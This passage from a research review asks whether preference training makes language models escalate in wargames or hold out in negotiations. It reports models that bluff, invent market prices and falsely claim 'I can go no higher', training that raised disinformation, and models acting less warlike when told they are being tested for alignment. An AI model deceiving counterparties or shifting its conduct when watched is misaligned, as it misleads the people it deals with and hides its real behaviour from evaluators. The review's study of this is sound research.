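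A later partial replication suggests that instruction training matters a lot. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, ran the neutral scenario with Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small model that had instruction training but, by their account, no RLHF. Each nation took about 32 actions per game, of which an average of 0.08 were nuclear. This rate, about 0.25%, is close to those of GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat. A result from one small model made by another company isn't conclusive, but it weakens the case that raters' preferences kept the other models from launching nuclear weapons.

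RLHF also can't explain why GPT-3.5 scored twice as high as GPT-4, since both had gone through it. Rivera and colleagues say they would need details of the training to explain that gap. They guess that models escalate at all because scholars of international relations write more about how crises escalate than about how they calm down. If so, models would have learned the tendency from pretraining text, before any rater saw their answers.

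Matlin (2026) warns in *Position* that escalation can also come from the wording of the language model that narrates a wargame and decides what happens in it. GPT-3.5 narrated all of Rivera and colleagues' games and had the highest escalation score in their neutral scenario.

### Twenty-one nuclear crises

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, used fixed rules instead of a narrator. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games as leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and chose an action without seeing what the other had chosen. The action could differ from the announcement. The models had 30 options, and Payne gave each a value that they couldn't see. Eight options gave ground, from a symbolic gesture (−5) to complete surrender (−95). One returned all forces to their pre-crisis positions (0). The other 21 ranged from a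 diplomatic protest (3) to all-out nuclear war (1,000).

In 329 turns, no model chose any of the eight conceding options. The mildest action any model took was returning to the starting position, which accounted for 6.9% of actions.

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently depending on whether the scenario had a deadline:

| GPT-5.2 | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Average action | 78 | 200 |
| Median of the highest action in each game | 175 | 900 |
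| Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | 17% | 100% |
| Wins against the other two models | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

On Payne's scale, 175 means moving tactical nuclear weapons forward, and 900 falls between threatening the enemy's major cities and issuing a final warning before striking them.

Payne hypothesises that RLHF produced the restraint. Raters reward answers that seem helpful, harmless and honest, so a model rewarded for diplomatic language may come to treat de-escalation as valuable in itself. Certain defeat at a deadline could then override the habit without erasing it. In support, Payne notes that GPT-5.2 never deliberately chose all-out nuclear war. It reached that level twice, but only because the simulation sometimes made a nuclear action more severe than the player had intended. In one case, it had described its choice as strictly limited to military targets.

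Payne admits that this is "impossible to prove" from outside OpenAI. Outsiders can't see how the company trained GPT-5.2, and the restraint could come from some other difference between the models.

The other two models' results also make the hypothesis harder to accept. Anthropic trains Claude partly on people's judgements too, yet Claude threatened strategic nuclear strikes in 64% of its games, and its median peak was about 850 with or without a deadline. RLHF could explain the contrast only if OpenAI's raters favoured restraint more than Anthropic's, or if OpenAI gave their ratings more weight, and Payne has no evidence of either.

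GPT-5.2's threats don't fully fit the survey evidence either. It made 241 conditional threats, seven times as many as Claude, and often failed to carry them out. If raters penalise unfulfilled threats as publics penalise leaders for them, a model trained on their votes should either threaten less or follow through more. But OpenAI's raters may never have compared replies in a long negotiation after the condition for an earlier threat had been met.

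### Avoiding violence without giving ground

When GPT-5.2 played against itself, the game ran the full 40 turns. Neither side went further than announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. One side slowly lost territory, but neither made a concession. In *Shall we play a game?*, a summary for general readers, Payne writes that models would reduce the violence "but never actually give ground".

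Restraint here means avoiding or limiting force, while concession means accepting worse terms. A model acting for a seller shows restraint without conceding anything if it politely refuses every offer below $200. If it accepts $170 while threatening to publish the buyer's phone number, it concedes $30 but isn't restrained. GPT-5.2 showed restraint but made no concessions when it reached a stalemate with itself.

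Even if raters strongly dislike violence, training on their votes could easily make a model less violent without teaching it to compromise. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model in a border crisis attacks 20% of the time, holds its position peacefully 75% of the time and withdraws 5% of the time. Raters prefer holding to attacking by 80% to 20%, but they split evenly between holding and withdrawing. Under the idealised formula for RLHF, training with a penalty weight of 0.1 would almost eliminate attacks and raise holding to about 94%. Withdrawal would rise only to about 6%, because raters didn't prefer it to holding.

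Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, found a similar split between restraint and cooperation. They gave eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, 151 scenarios written by experts. In nuclear crises, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in under 2% of its answers and to threaten their use in 8% to 22%. Claude never chose to use them and was among the least forceful models in these crises. Yet it refused to cooperate with arms-control agreements more often than five of the other seven models. GPT-5.2 was among the most willing to cooperate, doing so 56% of the time.

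Refusing to cooperate isn't necessarily a mistake, since some agreements may be bad for the state concerned, and Jensen and colleagues don't mark any answer as correct. But a developer who tested only whether a model starts wars would learn little about whether it accepts limits on its own side.

### What the game rewarded

Payne's rules gave the players good reasons not to concede. On each turn, the side that took the more forceful action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a lead of five points won the game. A side that gave ground while its opponent held firm would lose territory and get nothing in return. Only one of the conceding options, ceasing military activity and proposing a ceasefire, resembled an offer. Players could not trade part of the territory for peace, the kind of compromise that Brutger's respondents preferred to a plain retreat. The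 zero is therefore better evidence of how models treat retreat than of how they treat compromise.

Payne also told the models that backing down would have bad consequences. In one scenario, allies would defect if the leader looked weak, which in effect wrote audience costs into the instructions. In another, the enemy was about to launch, and success required "decisive nuclear action". A model that followed these instructions would refuse to concede regardless of what raters had taught it.

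The count also depends on how Payne sorted the options. He classed returning all forces to their original positions as the status quo, but a side that has advanced would have to pull back to do this. Some of the 45 times that models chose this option might reasonably count as concessions.

The comparison between games with and without a deadline is weaker than it appears in the GPT-5.2 table. Only nine games had no deadline and twelve had one, and no scenario appeared in both groups. The deadline games included the scenario that called for nuclear action and another in which defeat would destroy the regime. Payne acknowledges that the design can't fully separate the deadline's effect from the scenario's, but argues that the models behaved consistently enough across scenarios to make the deadline the more likely cause.

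A much simpler game isolates the deadline. Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, had two copies of a model choose between attacking and doing nothing, for up to ten rounds. Attacking a peaceful opponent was the best outcome for either player, and being attacked while peaceful was the worst, but both did better under mutual peace than under mutual attack. Chupilkin ran 80 games of each version, divided equally among two OpenAI models, one from Anthropic and one from Google:

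| Version | Games that ended in war |
|---|---|
| Players don't know how long the game will last | 65% |
| Players know it will last ten rounds | 100% |
| Unknown length, players can send public messages | 42.5% |
| Unknown length, three players | 81.3% |

The only difference between the first two versions was what the players knew about the ending. An attacker in the last round has no future cooperation to lose, so a player who expects a last-round attack has a reason to strike one round earlier. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Chupilkin found this argument in the models' private notes. GPT-5.2's escalation under a deadline may therefore be ordinary strategic reasoning rather than a failure of trained restraint under pressure. But Chupilkin's players could only attack or do nothing, so they also had no way to make a concession.

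### When models choose to negotiate

Payne had reported much more cautious behaviour six months before publishing the crisis games. In *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk* (2025), five model versions each made single decisions in maritime, border and trade disputes. They could negotiate for a guaranteed half point, match the other side for an even chance of one point, or escalate for a one-in-four chance of two points. All three options were worth half a point on average.

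In more than 700 decisions in English, the models chose to escalate only once. They often chose to negotiate a partial settlement, but less often when Payne described the dispute as a threat of loss rather than a chance to gain. The rate of negotiation ranged from 24% to 88%, depending on the dispute and this framing. In the border dispute, it was 67.5% when the models stood to gain and 25% when they stood to lose. In one loss scenario, OpenAI's o3 objected that negotiating would permanently give up half of the area and reward the incursion.

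Both of Payne's studies tested Claude Sonnet 4. It rarely or never escalated in the single decisions but regularly threatened cities in the crisis games. Its training was the same, so the difference must come from the set-up. Escalation in the single decisions added risk without raising the average return, while in the crisis games it won territory. The games also let the two sides provoke each other over many turns. Inferring raters' preferences from Claude's behaviour would therefore lead to opposite conclusions in the two studies.

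Models may also be more willing to concede if they can ask for something in return. Jensen and colleagues reran a sample of their questions with an extra option, "None of the above", and let the models propose their own course of action. On arms control questions, the models rejected the listed options in 14 of 24 answers and each time proposed cooperating on certain conditions. Payne's crisis games had no such option. A bargaining model that never withdraws unilaterally might still offer to withdraw if the other side does too.

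### Prompts and languages

Elbaum and Panter tested whether an ordinary user could make a model less warlike without retraining it. They added fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800 words, or lowered the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's choices are.

| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.37 | – |
| Model considers how to balance its goals against the risk of an unwanted reaction | 4.61 | 28% |
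| Temperature cut from 1 to 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Model considers how to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |

One sentence about de-escalation changed this model's behaviour a great deal, whatever its training had taught it. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. But they acknowledge that they did not measure whether the nations achieved their goals. A lower score could mean better diplomacy, or that a nation gave up something its government cared about. Similarly, a seller might know that the model had stopped making threats but not what price it got.

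The temperature result suggests that some escalation comes from unlikely choices rather than a settled tendency. When Jensen and colleagues put the same crisis question to a model five times, all five answers agreed for only 43% of questions. Payne's 21 games, spread over three models and seven scenarios, are therefore too few to separate a trained habit from chance in any one scenario.

The language a model reasons in can matter even more than the prompt. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked models to advise a nuclear-armed country in the last round of a contest with an opponent that couldn't retaliate. The prompt described the task as an academic game, said that the country's leaders expected to win, and didn't mention civilians or morality. When the country was already winning comfortably, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs in English and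 none in Japanese. In a separate test, Touchent kept the prompt in English and told the model which language to reason in. The model launched in 93% of runs when reasoning in English and 37% when reasoning in Japanese.

Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons deals more with their human cost, and the model's Japanese reasoning did mention moral costs that were not in the prompt. But switching away from English doesn't always make models more peaceful. In Payne's 2025 study, models responding to a border dispute escalated in 3% to 6% of decisions in French, compared with almost none in English.

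GPT-5.2 launched in 93% to 100% of runs in every language and situation that Touchent tried, including when its country was far ahead. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that RLHF made it restrained except when it faces defeat. Differences between the set-ups could explain the conflict, since Touchent's model made one decision in a final round and faced no retaliation, while Payne's faced another nuclear power over many turns. GPT-5.2's restraint seems to depend heavily on the situation, as it was the most restrained of Payne's three models when there was no deadline but one of the least restrained of Touchent's nine.

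### Newer models and the effect of being tested

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (September 2026), League and Dawson wrote that the source was still unknown. They had run their own wargame, in which AI players led two nuclear-armed nations with a long-standing border dispute.

A test from the same month included newer models, such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin asked 20 models how willing they would be, on a scale from 0 to 100, to start a full-scale war to force another government to change a policy. The scenarios varied the chance of success, domestic support, civilian and military deaths, and economic cost. Half of the prompts began with the extra sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values."

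That sentence lowered average willingness from 20.7 to 7.3, and all 20 models became less willing. It mainly reduced the effect of reasons for war. A high chance of success and strong domestic support still raised willingness, but by less. The models did not clearly give more weight to civilian deaths.

The effect is indirect evidence about raters. If models have learned what evaluators approve of, they seem to have learned that evaluators want fewer wars. But they could instead have responded to the ordinary meaning of "human values", without learning anything from raters' votes. Chupilkin also asked only about starting a war, so a model could give the lowest score and still refuse to concede anything in the dispute.

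The same sentence could be added to a negotiation in which each side can make conditional offers. A researcher would then count threats and concessions separately, with and without the sentence. If threats fell but concessions stayed the same, the models would have linked evaluators' approval with restraint but not with compromise.

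## Training experiments that made models concede more or less

Researchers can learn more about which part of a model's training causes its behaviour by changing the training and watching how the model then bargains. Observing a trained model in a simulated crisis can't show this. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 changed the training without human raters' votes. If their models still became tougher, toughness in a trained model need not come from raters.

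### Learning to give money away

In *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations*, Sadab, Hasnain and colleagues (2026) had 15 AI agents ask each other for money. In each of 1,049 games, a "holder" had $100 and was told to keep as much as possible, while a "requester" had up to ten messages to raise money for a cause. The requester could appeal to emotion or logic but not threaten or deceive. The holder's identity explained 47% of the variation in the amount given, and the requester's explained only 2%. Without the most extreme agents, the figures were 22% and 4%.

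The researchers had trained two of these agents by fine-tuning small models on 8,000 dialogues in which the assistant always tries to persuade someone. As a holder, the original Qwen3-8B gave away 12% of its money, while the fine-tuned version gave away 84% with the same prompts and opponents. The other agent, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, gave away 43% after fine-tuning, but the tournament didn't include its original version for comparison.

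Sadab and colleagues' explanation is that the dialogues contained almost no refusals. That is plausible, but they didn't test this by training another model on similar dialogues that included refusals. They also added a short empathetic opening to most of the assistant's turns, which may have taught the models to respond warmly to any request. The training apparently did little to make the Qwen model more persuasive. As a requester, the fine-tuned version raised 20% of the other side's money, while the original raised about 18% in the half of its games that a technical fault didn't cut short. A company that trains a shop's chatbot on sales dialogues could therefore end up with one that hands out discounts, even if no raters rewarded generosity.

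The reverse experiment trained a smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on 842 replies by Grok 4 and Grok 4.1 Fast, two agents that had never lost as holders. The replies came from games in which they gave nothing. The small model's losses fell from 95% to 1%, but it faced only two requesters, both versions of the same small model. Constant refusal is also a perfect strategy in this game because the holder gets nothing in return for a gift, whereas a phone seller who learned to refuse every offer would never sell the phone.

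### Why the first reply matters

Holders that refused the first request more often tended to lose less. Across the 15 agents, the rank correlation between first-turn refusals and total losses was −0.73, where −1 would mean the rankings were exact opposites. The correlation was about the same when Sadab and colleagues measured refusals in one half of the games and losses in the other.

The size of the first gift mattered too. Holders that began by giving $5 or less later gave everything in 4% of games, compared with 80% for those that began with $25 to $50. Part of this link is arithmetic, since a large first gift leaves less to give. But a holder could also do well by starting small. Gemini 2.5 Flash refused only 27% of first requests, but its average first gift was under $5 and it lost just 11% overall.

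*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) found that when both sides had something to trade, the final agreements between AI negotiators depended heavily on the opening offers rather than on how much each side valued the different terms.

Raters who compare two replies to a buyer's first message may therefore be judging the most important turn of the negotiation. If their choices lead the model to open with $170 instead of repeating $200, the final price could fall by more than $30, because any later concessions would start from $170.

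### Rewarding the price

Training can also reward a model for the terms it obtains. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* describes how Microsoft researchers did this with a model of 4 billion parameters on six tasks, including haggling over Craigslist items, dividing camping supplies and scheduling meetings. They first trained a separate specialist for each task and then combined the specialists' skills in one model. The Craigslist specialist began by imitating example negotiations. It then went through reinforcement learning, with a score for each finished negotiation. A buyer's score was

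(listing price − deal price) / (listing price − buyer's target price)

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1. Running out of time scored 0. The table converts the buyer's average offers into dollars for an item listed at $275 with a target of $209.

| Buyer | First offer | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | $212 | $232 | $236 | $239 |
| After imitation | $129 | $189 | $204 | $205 |
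| After reinforcement learning | $111 | $161 | $194 | $210 |

Most of the drop in the first offer came from imitation. Reinforcement learning lowered it a little further and also kept the second and third offers lower. The fully trained buyer raised its offer by nearly $100 over four rounds, while the original raised its offer by $27. The trained buyer would therefore seem softer if toughness were measured only by the size of concessions, even though its offers stayed lower throughout. The buyer's average score rose from 0.32 to 0.58.

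After reinforcement learning, 13.3% of the buyer's messages contained phrases such as "final offer" and "firm limit". In a second count in the same paper, which probably used a longer list of phrases, firm language rose from 3% before reinforcement learning to 23% after it. Polite language fell from 53% of messages to 15% after imitation training, then recovered to 51% after reinforcement learning. The reward depended only on price, so politeness may have returned because it kept sellers talking.

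Reinforcement learning didn't always produce firm language. In a game about dividing books, hats and balls, the share of messages with firm phrases stayed at 2%, although the model rejected more proposals. The model failed to reach a deal in 0.5% of games, compared with 4.5% for a version trained by imitation alone. In the scheduling task, by contrast, the trained model arranged fewer meetings (74% against 92% for a model trained on a different task) but got its principal's favourite time more than twice as often.

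Imitation also taught the Craigslist buyer to mislead. The share of its messages that referred to market prices rose from 4% to 30%, though the task supplied no such prices, so the buyer must have invented some of them. The price reward did not discourage bluffing either, since a buyer that called $165 its final offer and then paid $190 would score the same as one that paid $190 without bluffing.

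Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, skipped the imitation stage. They rewarded a buyer for its share of the gap between its budget and the seller's cost, gave it nothing for a failed deal, and penalised any offer above its budget. The buyer quickly learned to open low, and for a while sellers kept walking away. It then raised its opening offers slightly and closed more deals. Later it lowered them again, but by then it was persuasive enough to keep closing about 90% of deals.

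Over the whole test, training raised the buyer's deal rate from 73% to 92% and its share of the gap in completed deals from 24% to 84%. For one item with a list price of $70 and a buyer's budget of $56, the untrained buyer opened at $50 and jumped to $56 on its next turn. The trained buyer opened at $10 and got the item for $30 after falsely saying "I can go no higher". The seller was a copy of the untrained model and may have conceded easily. When GPT-5.4 was the seller, the trained buyer closed only 75% of deals, while GPT-5.4 closed 91% as the buyer. The trained buyer still had a higher average reward than GPT-5.4, 0.41 compared with 0.18.

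These results suggest that any tough model could have become tough for reasons other than rater preference. A model that a developer has rewarded for good prices may bluff and demand a lot even if raters dislike both. Raters may have influenced the starting models earlier, during their general training as assistants, but the additional toughness came from training on examples and rewards for good prices.

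### When rewarding results makes a model softer

Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues' *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) found that reinforcement learning reversed the effects of imitation. The paper trained two Qwen3 models to imitate negotiations between copies of DeepSeek-R1, then used reinforcement learning to reward them for their results against GPT-4.1. The smaller model's share of the available gains as a buyer rose from 22% to 41% after imitation, then fell to 20% after reinforcement learning. Imitation also made the models close fewer deals, and the number recovered with reinforcement learning.

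Bergemann and colleagues blame the reward, which was zero both for a deal at a loss and for walking away, so a model gained nothing by refusing a bad deal. Liu and colleagues penalised offers above the buyer's budget, which may help explain why their buyer stayed tough. But the two studies also used different models, opponents and starting points, so comparing them can't show whether the rewards caused the difference.

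A penalty for failed deals doesn't necessarily make a seller timid. Tabacof and Joglekar (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, trained sellers to negotiate contracts with seven to ten terms. A completed deal scored between 0 and 1, depending on how good it was for the seller, and a failed one scored −0.3, so even the worst contract scored higher than no deal.

Before training, the sellers proposed specific terms in their opening message in at most 26% of games. After training at a higher learning rate, two larger sellers did so in 77% and nearly 100% of games, typically naming about six terms. They would have scored about 0.75 if buyers had accepted these openings unchanged, about 0.13 more than they scored in the eventual deals. They could still be courteous, and one told a buyer "I really appreciate you being willing to keep the Premium interior". Tabacof and Joglekar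 chose to examine the openings after seeing the results, and they can't say whether the openings caused the higher scores.

### Training on an audience's choices

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models on choices between two texts, which is closer to how a rater works than training on examples or prices. Two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, wrote sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people with different personas chose between them. The researchers then trained the model to imitate the version that the majority had chosen. In a second method, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the simulated people's comments.

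The table gives the results for text feedback. A gain of 5 points means the trained model won 55% of contests against its untrained version. The other figures are the percentages of messages that another model, GPT-4o, flagged as harmful before and after training.

| | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in sales | 0.5 points | 5.9 points |
| Misrepresented products | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Gain in elections | 3.0 points | 4.9 points |
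| Populist campaign messages | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Campaign disinformation | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Gain on social media | 7.5 points | 2.4 points |
| Social media disinformation | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| Posts encouraging harmful behaviour | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |

Nine of the ten harm measures rose, but most started low and rose by less than two percentage points. The paper's headline figures look larger because they are relative increases. For example, the 188.6% rise in disinformation is Qwen's increase from 1.7% to 4.8%. Some headline figures reported together also come from different experiments. The 6.3% gain in sales came from the first training method, while the 14.0% rise in misrepresentation came from text feedback.

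The campaign messages are the most relevant to toughness. Before training, one message described a candidate as a defender of the Constitution, but after training it said the candidate opposed the "radical progressive left's assault" on the Constitution. Simulated voters may have rewarded hostility towards an opponent, much as onlookers might reward a negotiator for sounding aggressive. But nobody in these tasks had to reach an agreement, so the study can't show whether the audience would have punished a concession.

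All 20 simulated people ran on the same model, GPT-4o-mini, so any bias it has towards dramatic language could affect every vote. El and Zou checked one result with human participants, who chose the trained Llama model's sales pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), almost the same as the 55.9% in simulation. They made no such check for elections, so nobody knows whether human voters would have chosen the more populist messages. They also don't report training a model on randomly chosen messages, which would have shown how much of the change came from the audience's choices rather than from further training of any kind.

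### Comparing models before and after preference training

Another way to look for raters' influence is to compare a base model, which has learned only to predict text, with the assistant its developer made from it. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) compared 120 such pairs in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*. They gave the models transcripts of games people had played and checked how well the probability each model put on accepting an offer matched the person's decision.

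In games about dividing money, the base model predicted people's behaviour better than the assistant did in 75 of 79 usable pairs, and in price negotiations in 25 of 26. But the assistants predicted better in the first round, before the players had any history with each other. The researchers suggest that preference training moves models towards behaviour that people approve of, such as fairness and cooperation, and away from the bluffing and retaliation that people show in longer games. If so, raters would be making models more conciliatory.

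The correlations don't show whether assistants that predict people badly expect too many acceptances or too many refusals. In a separate set of one-round games, the assistants' predictions were closer to the Nash equilibrium, in which each player's choice is the best response to the other's. The equilibrium isn't always the friendly choice. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, both players betray each other.

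The models were also predicting what other people would do rather than bargaining for themselves. Most of the assistants had gone through instruction training as well as preference training, the same problem that weakens the comparison with GPT-4-Base in the wargames.

The study also warns against using assistants to simulate voters, because assistants may choose what people endorse rather than what people would pick. This warning applies less clearly to El and Zou's audience, because choosing between two campaign messages is a single decision, and assistants predicted people better than base models did in one-round games and lottery choices.

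### Changing only the signal

To isolate the effect of human preferences, researchers would need to train copies of the same model on the same scenarios and change only the signal. They could start with a model that has had instruction training but no preference training, and have it write two replies at each of several thousand points in a set of negotiations. They would then pick a winner from each pair in three ways:

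- human raters choose the reply they prefer
- the researchers play out the rest of the negotiation several times from each reply, and choose the one with the better average result for the principal
- a coin toss decides

A separate copy of the model would train on each set of winners, using the same method and number of steps. Comparing the rater-trained copy with the coin-toss copy would measure the effect of human preferences, because both would have trained the same amount on the model's own replies. Comparing the rater-trained copy with the results-trained copy would show whether raters make a model tougher than good results require. A fourth copy, trained on the choices of a simulated audience, would show whether simulated people can stand in for human raters.

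None of these studies compares a model trained on human preferences with a matching copy trained on a different signal. Oh and colleagues used human preferences in their AgoraBench fine-tuning, but did not have such a copy for comparison.

The experiment would need several training runs for each signal and more than one learning rate, the setting that controls how much each step changes the model. When Tabacof and Joglekar tripled the learning rate, one small seller model's improvement rose from 0.02 to 0.09. Raters could therefore appear to have no effect if the experiment used a single, badly chosen rate. The trained copies should also negotiate against models from several companies. At a very high learning rate, another of Tabacof and Joglekar's sellers improved mainly against a buyer from the same model family as the buyers it had trained with.

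Researchers could start with a small test of first replies. Sadab and colleagues found that 20 opening turns per agent were enough to rank the agents by their later losses almost as well as with a much larger sample. A full test would also record prices, completed deals, threats and false claims that an offer is final.

The most informative pairs would be those in which raters prefer the reply that leads to the worse result. For example, raters might prefer "$200 is final" to an offer of $170, even though the final demand usually drives the buyer away. The copy trained on their votes would then lose sales that the copy trained on results would make, and the researchers could attribute the lost sales to the raters.

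## Changing what raters are told

A rater asked to pick the better of two negotiations must first decide what "better" means. Some will judge by the price, others by manners or by whether the seller kept their promises. If the developer tells raters which standard to use, a model trained on their ratings of the same transcripts could learn different behaviour.

Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Design with Language Models*, tried this with a language model as the judge. They trained a negotiator on a game in which two players divide books, hats and balls. The players value the items differently, and neither scores any points without an agreement. For each of four bargaining styles, the researchers gave GPT-3 three example negotiations, each with a short explanation and a yes-or-no verdict on whether the negotiator had shown that style. GPT-3 then judged new negotiations, and reinforcement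 learning rewarded the negotiator for every "yes".

The researchers also had an exact definition of each style, which they used to check the results but did not show to GPT-3. On average, the trained negotiators met the definition 80% of the time. Negotiators that learned from the definition met it 84% of the time, and those that learned from a conventional classifier with the same three examples met it 33% of the time.

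| Style | Definition | Points ahead of partner | Messages that were not repeats | Negotiations ending in agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-over | Gets fewer points than the partner | −2.95 | 82% | 100% |
| Versatile | Never repeats a proposal | 0.17 | 99% | 98% |
| Stubborn | Keeps repeating a proposal | 1.36 | 52% | 82% |
| Competitive | Gets more points than the partner | 2.92 | 74% | 88% |

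"Competitive" is defined by the outcome a negotiator gets, and "stubborn" by how it negotiates. The stubborn negotiator repeated itself most and lost the most deals. Its average lead was less than half the competitive negotiator's, although its results varied widely. A developer who wants good prices should therefore ask judges about prices rather than firmness.

In a simpler game, where one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or refuses, GPT-3 could learn a player's standard from one example with an explanation. Without the explanation, its accuracy fell by an average of 32%. Guidelines for human raters might also work better if they explained their examples.

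In a pilot study, ten people each chose a style for their own negotiator and labelled three examples. They rated the resulting negotiator 3.72 out of 5 for matching their style, and rated one trained on the reversed labels 1.56. Four chose a gentle style, such as "polite" or "considerate", four chose a hard one, such as "stubborn" or "ambitious", and two chose "versatile". The group had no common taste for toughness, though ten people are too few to represent the public. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* describes a system that accommodates such differences by learning a separate reward model for each user. A language model first leads the user through a dialogue about an agent's behaviour, which helps them work out what they want.

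Kwon and colleagues' main results show that a stated standard can shape how a negotiator behaves if the judge applies it. But their judge was a model, and human raters may read the guidelines and still choose the reply they like.

### Whose side the rater takes

A developer could tell raters whose side to judge from. This would target the bias of onlookers, who lose nothing when a model carries out a pointless threat. In Casler and Clark's tariff surveys, people generally supported backing down, apparently because they expected to pay for the tariffs. A rater judging from the phone owner's side might likewise notice that taking the listing down loses the sale. This evidence is indirect, since a rater would only imagine the loss. Oh and colleagues had all their AgoraBench raters judge from the buyer's side, so their survey can't show how ratings would differ from another standpoint.

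Asking raters to imagine they are the principal also has a drawback. Cheng and colleagues' participants rated a reply more highly when it took their side in a quarrel they had only imagined, so "Imagine you are the seller" might lead raters to take offence at the $120 offer. "Choose the reply that leaves the seller better off" might work better, because it specifies the same side without asking raters to put themselves in the seller's place.

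Raters also need to know what the model owes the buyer. A developer could base rating guidelines for this on rules that AI companies have published. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) tells Claude to be "honest and considerate toward the other party in a negotiation scenario", but not to represent that party's interests. If the other negotiator is an AI agent, Claude should be courteous as long as the agent is, and may treat it with suspicion if it shows ill intent.

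OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) has a broader rule on honesty. By default, a model should not mislead users, developers or third parties, which would include a buyer. Only an explicit instruction can override this default. If a seller asks for the best possible price and the model invents a rival offer of $195, the model breaks the rule, because asking for a good price isn't an instruction to lie. If the seller had told the model to invent the offer, that instruction could override the default, although OpenAI warns that using its models to mislead people may violate its usage policies. A rater applying this rule would therefore have to see the seller's instructions as well as the conversation.

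This wording dates from October 2025. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe updates in December 2025 and August 2026, and neither summary mentions a change to the rule on misleading third parties. The *Model Spec* describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, and the company acknowledged in the October version that they didn't yet fully behave that way.

Neither company's rule on honesty determines how much a model should concede. A model could be honest and considerate while refusing every offer below $200, so raters would still need some way to judge whether refusing was wise.

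### What each side gains and what no deal costs

One way to counter the fixed-pie error is to show raters what each outcome is worth to both sides. When the phone's seller was moving house, for example, a sale at $165 with collection this week was better for both sides than one at $180 with collection next week. A rater who doesn't know what quick collection is worth to each side would see only a $15 concession.

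Raters also need to know what the seller would have if the talks failed. Suppose a trade-in shop would pay $140 for the phone, and the buyer will pay $170 now but might pay $200 if the seller holds out. Let *p* be the chance that holding out works. If it fails, the seller goes to the shop, so holding out is worth 140 + 60*p* dollars on average. That beats the $170 offer only if *p* is above 50%. If the seller has no other way to sell the phone, holding out is worth 200*p* dollars, and *p* must be above 85%. A rater who sees only "$200 is final" can't tell which case applies.

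Survey experiments suggest that what people are told about a concession can change how they judge it. In Levy and colleagues' study, a good reason for backing down removed the penalty. Raters might be just as forgiving of a seller who drops a deadline if they can see that the alternative was no sale.

A negotiator can take account of failed deals without being weak. *Be Selfish, But Wisely* (2023) trained agents on the same kind of game with books, hats and balls, then had them negotiate with people. The best-performing agent pursued its own score while avoiding walkaways, and it created value for its human partners too. That result came from changing the agent's training, so it doesn't show how raters would respond to information about failed deals.

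The information could also mislead raters. If they know something the model didn't, such as the buyer's true limit, they may mark the model down for not acting on it. If they see both sides' gains, they may favour equal ones, as Gottfried and Trager's respondents did with the Arctic. A seller who could have got $180 would then lose money because raters preferred equal gains, unless the instructions also told them whose side to take.

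### Separate scores for manner, honesty and outcome

When a rater prefers a courteous reply that offers $170 to a blunt one that holds at $200, the vote counts in favour of both the courtesy and the lower price. A developer could instead ask raters separately how the model treated the buyer, whether its statements were true, and how well the seller did. Separate questions are meant to reduce the tendency to let one quality influence the judgement of another, which may be why Jeong and colleagues' participants so often expected the warm buyer to get the better deal.

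A computer can score the price without a rater. Liu and colleagues report separate figures for how often their buyer reached a deal, how much of the available gap it won, and how often it exceeded its budget. None of these figures measures honesty, so the buyer's false claim "I can go no higher" did not lower its scores. A rater who could see the buyer's real budget would have known the claim was false.

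But separate scores help only with qualities that raters can recognise. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' study called the sycophantic model objective about as often as the critical one, and Li and colleagues' crowd workers often disagreed with experts about tactics. Scores for objectivity or manner could therefore be unreliable.

The developer must also decide how much each score counts. If manner counts for too much, training will favour a model that is polite but gives money away. One option is to reject any reply containing a false statement and rank the rest mainly by outcome, with manner as a tiebreaker. Raters would then supply the facts about each reply, and the developer would be responsible for the trade-off between outcome and manner.

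### Instructing people and discarding feedback

Macé and colleagues proposed in 2023 that developers instruct human overseers on what to demonstrate when several agents interact, so that a model imitating them doesn't learn spite. Their proposal concerned people who show a model what to do, but it extends easily to people who compare its replies. Developers could give the guideline "decline without punishing the buyer" both to people writing example replies to a lowball offer and to people choosing between two replies.

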